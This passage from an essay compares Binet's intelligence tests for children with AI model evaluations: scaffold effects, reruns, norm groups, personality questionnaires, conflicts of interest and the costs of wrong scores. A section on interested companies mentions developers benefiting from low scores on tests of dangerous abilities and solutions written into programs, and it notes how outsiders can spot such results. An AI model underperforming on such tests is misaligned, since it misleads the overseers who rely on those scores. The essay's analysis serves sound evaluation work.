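Going from the older model in the plain scaffold to the newer model in the scaffold with memory adds 90 points. If the evaluator changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 20 points and the model adds 70. If the evaluator changes the model first, the scaffold adds 40 and the model adds 50. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the newer model makes better use of the memory.

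The scaffold's effect also varies with the model and the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2 percent of a set of programming tasks in one scaffold and 38.8 percent in another, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 differed by only about four points across three scaffolds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

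For most purposes, it is more useful to ask whether the scaffold supplies the answer and whether people will have the same scaffold when they use the model. Giving a model general memory is like letting a child take notes, while giving it a strategy written for one game is like whispering the solution. An evaluator can detect that kind of help by keeping the scaffold and changing the game. When this was done with Opus 4.6, its score fell to zero.

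Some scaffolds are harder to classify. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99 percent on the public games. The method is general, but its designers could study those games. They also reran any game that scored below 80 with the second model and kept the better score. The result shows that the models can do far more than their official scores suggest, but it doesn't show how well Schema would do on games its designers had never seen.

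The comparison between children and models holds well when it comes to help, because both kinds of score depend partly on the help given. It fails in one respect because Binet could leave a child to work alone, but a model's parameters do nothing until software feeds them text and picks the next word. Every model score therefore reflects some help, though the amount varies.

### A year later

Binet and Simon withheld a prognosis because a child such as Lay. might move up a grade within a few years. A released model does not develop this way, because its weights, the parameters set in training, stay fixed until the company retrains or replaces it. The same test under the same conditions should therefore give the same result a year later, apart from chance variation.

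There are a few exceptions. One agent on ARC Prize's community leaderboard updates its weights as it moves from game to game and scored 63.1 percent on the public games. Many other agents keep notes between tasks, which can improve their results without changing their weights.

More often, a fixed model's results improve because people find better ways to use it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. An evaluator therefore still has reason to withhold a forecast, though not the reason Binet had. Work on the model's scaffold might improve its results, even though the model itself will not improve with time.

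The comparison fails when people talk about a series of models as if it were one child growing up. A successor has different weights, so it is more like a younger brother than the same child a year older. When Binet asked some forty teachers how they judged intelligence, some who were unsure about a child considered how bright the child's brother was. Binet and Simon objected that intelligence can vary a great deal within a family. Successive models tend to improve, because companies try to make each version better than the last. An older model's success is therefore a fairly good sign that its successor will succeed, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the successor will fail.

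### Starting again from the same state

Taking a test slightly changes the child who takes it. When Jeanjean retested five boys after two weeks, they did better, partly because they remembered the questions. A Belgian teacher who wanted to follow his pupils from year to year asked Binet for new tests.

An evaluator can test a model thousands of times, each time starting a new copy with no trace of the previous attempts. This lets the evaluator measure how much of a score is luck, which one session with a child can't show. It also allows much cleaner experiments. In the letter-crossing exercise, nobody can separate the effect of the examiner's absence from the effect of going last. With a model, both conditions can start from the same state, so neither has to come last.

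*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a critique of giving human tests to AI, points out two more advantages of testing models. Researchers can reorder the answer choices and see whether the model still picks the right one. They can also give several models the same extra training on a type of task before comparing them, whereas nobody can give two children the same upbringing before an exam.

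The comparison fails when a test is repeated, which makes a model easier to study than a child, but this advantage has limits. A company can change a model that it runs on its own computers, so outsiders who repeat a test may not be testing the same model. If the test questions end up in a later model's training data, that model can resemble a child who has seen the test. Running one model many times also provides evidence about that model only.

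### Compared with whom?

A mental level compares a child with other children, so it depends on which children are in the comparison group. Binet's 1911 table of norms used about twenty children of each age, all from two Paris schools. Binet and Simon warned that a different district might give different results because of its social conditions. The head of a school in the richest quarter of Paris had found pupils who were four and even five years ahead.

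The designers of a psychological test choose and score its questions using the answers of a sample of people. Sühr and colleagues argue that this dependence on human answers makes human tests unsuitable for measuring human traits in AI. Similarly, a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had stopped working.

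They put the argument more exactly with a simple model of how a trait produces an answer:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's answer to question i, ξ is the trait, such as sociability, and λᵢ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is everything else, including chance. A test used to compare two groups should have measurement invariance, which means that members of both groups with the same ξ give each answer equally often. If λᵢ is large for people and close to zero for language models, an answer that is evidence of sociability in a person is almost no evidence of it in a model.

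The comparison clearly fails for personality questionnaires. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" usually disagrees with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Among people, scores on opposite statements like these correlated between −.69 and −.82. Among models, they correlated between +.61 and +.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

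A model that answers 5 to every question on a five-point scale can score close to an ordinary person. The scorer counts the 5 for "talkative" as 5 but reverses the 5 for "quiet" to 1, so the average is 3. Writing new questions for models may not make their answers accurate. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models answered such questions, and their descriptions of themselves still did not match their behavior.

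*GYROval* also responds that strict invariance is too much to ask, because human surveys fail it too when researchers compare different populations. That is a fair objection to the strictest version of the rule, but it doesn't justify the personality scores, since a correlation with the opposite sign is much more than a small departure from invariance.

The best reply is that tests of ability have right answers. A proof is correct whoever writes it, and we can establish that a model solved 40 of 41 problems without a norm group. Binet could also see that René had counted thirteen sous without knowing how many other seven-year-olds could do the same. He needed to compare René with other children only to conclude that René had the intelligence of an eight-year-old.

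Sühr and colleagues accept part of this, agreeing that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests from scratch, and the models' scores changed but their order stayed the same. They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and competing commercial models seldom are.

The reply holds for the tasks in the test but not for everything people infer from the results. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also read a contract and knows not to invent a precedent, because in people these abilities tend to go together. A model that passes may lack those other abilities, and only tests on models can show which abilities go together in them.

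It is also unclear which models would belong to a norm group. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of them derive from a handful of originals. If, for example, a model beats 600 of 1,000 others, and someone then uploads 1,000 slightly altered copies of a weak model that it also beats, its rank rises from the 60th percentile to the 80th although the model hasn't changed. Grouping models by release date would come closest to Binet's age groups, but a few companies make most of the leading models, and release dates don't measure maturity as a child's age does. The comparison therefore fails on norms, because a model's score can show which tasks it did and how it ranks in a named list, but not whether it is normal for its age.

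### Coached children and interested companies

Binet expected some parents to lie. Those who wanted a child to stay in an ordinary school would insist, "My child understands everything". Those who wanted a place in an institution with free board and lodging might teach the child to fake a weak mind. Binet and Simon also suspected that a doctor who headed an institution might unconsciously rate patients too low when they arrived and too high when they left, which would make the treatment look good.

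There are close parallels for models. Companies that sell a model, and their investors, gain from high scores. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that AI developers can solve the problems of an intelligence test themselves and write the solution into the program, as one did in the 1960s. This is coaching in its fullest form, but a milder kind is common and legitimate. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that companies' own scores are consistently above the best open-source results, and attributes a gap of two to four percent to choices such as prompts and how answers are selected.

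Other people gain from low scores. Like Binet's doctor, a company that sells a scaffold benefits from a low score before the scaffold is added. A benchmark attracts more attention while models are failing it. A developer may avoid costly safeguards if its model does badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

A parent usually wants the child to seem either able or unable. An AI company can want the same model to score high in programming and low in hacking. These skills overlap, so outsiders can compare the results. If a model repairs obscure faults in large programs but fails every hacking task, they have reason to examine the hacking result further.

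Having a stake in a result does not prove that an organization cheated. OpenAI stood to gain from its complaint about ARC-AGI-3, but it was right that memory made a large difference. ARC Prize had reason to want its benchmark to stay difficult, yet it published Astra's near-perfect score.

Binet's advice on recording answers applies to models as well as children. He wanted examiners to write down a child's answers in enough detail for another person to judge them. He distrusted records that contained only plus and minus signs because they encouraged "negligence and even fraud" (Binet and Simon). A benchmark percentage published without the model's answers is the same kind of record, since nobody else can judge the answers from it.

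### Who is hurt by a wrong score

When a test underestimates a child, the child suffers. One of the teachers who answered Binet's questions had thought a pupil extremely limited. Years later the teacher found her working in a shop on the rue de Rivoli, where people valued her lively conversation, and decided that it was rash to call any schoolchild unintelligent. Carrie Buck suffered far more, because she was forcibly sterilized after being labeled feeble-minded. An overestimated child can also suffer, by struggling in an ordinary class without help.

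A wrong score for a model mostly harms other people. If a developer underestimates a model's hacking skill, the victims will be strangers. If users overestimate a model, they may rely on work that is wrong. Sühr and colleagues point to three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The researchers blame publicity about exam results for encouraging such misplaced trust, though the case doesn't show that these lawyers had heard of a model's exam score.

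The two errors call for opposite presumptions, as a simple calculation shows. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards cost A, and that leaving them out when the model is dangerous costs B. The safeguards are worth having if the expected loss without them, pB, is larger than the expected waste, (1 − p)A. This is true when

p > A / (A + B)

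If missing a danger would be 99 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them once the probability that the model has the dangerous ability is above 1 percent. If trusting an unreliable model would be nine times as bad for a lawyer as checking correct citations, the lawyer should skip the check only when the model is more than 90 percent likely to be reliable. So if the tests leave even odds in both cases, the developer should act as if the model has the dangerous ability, and the lawyer should act as if the model is unreliable.
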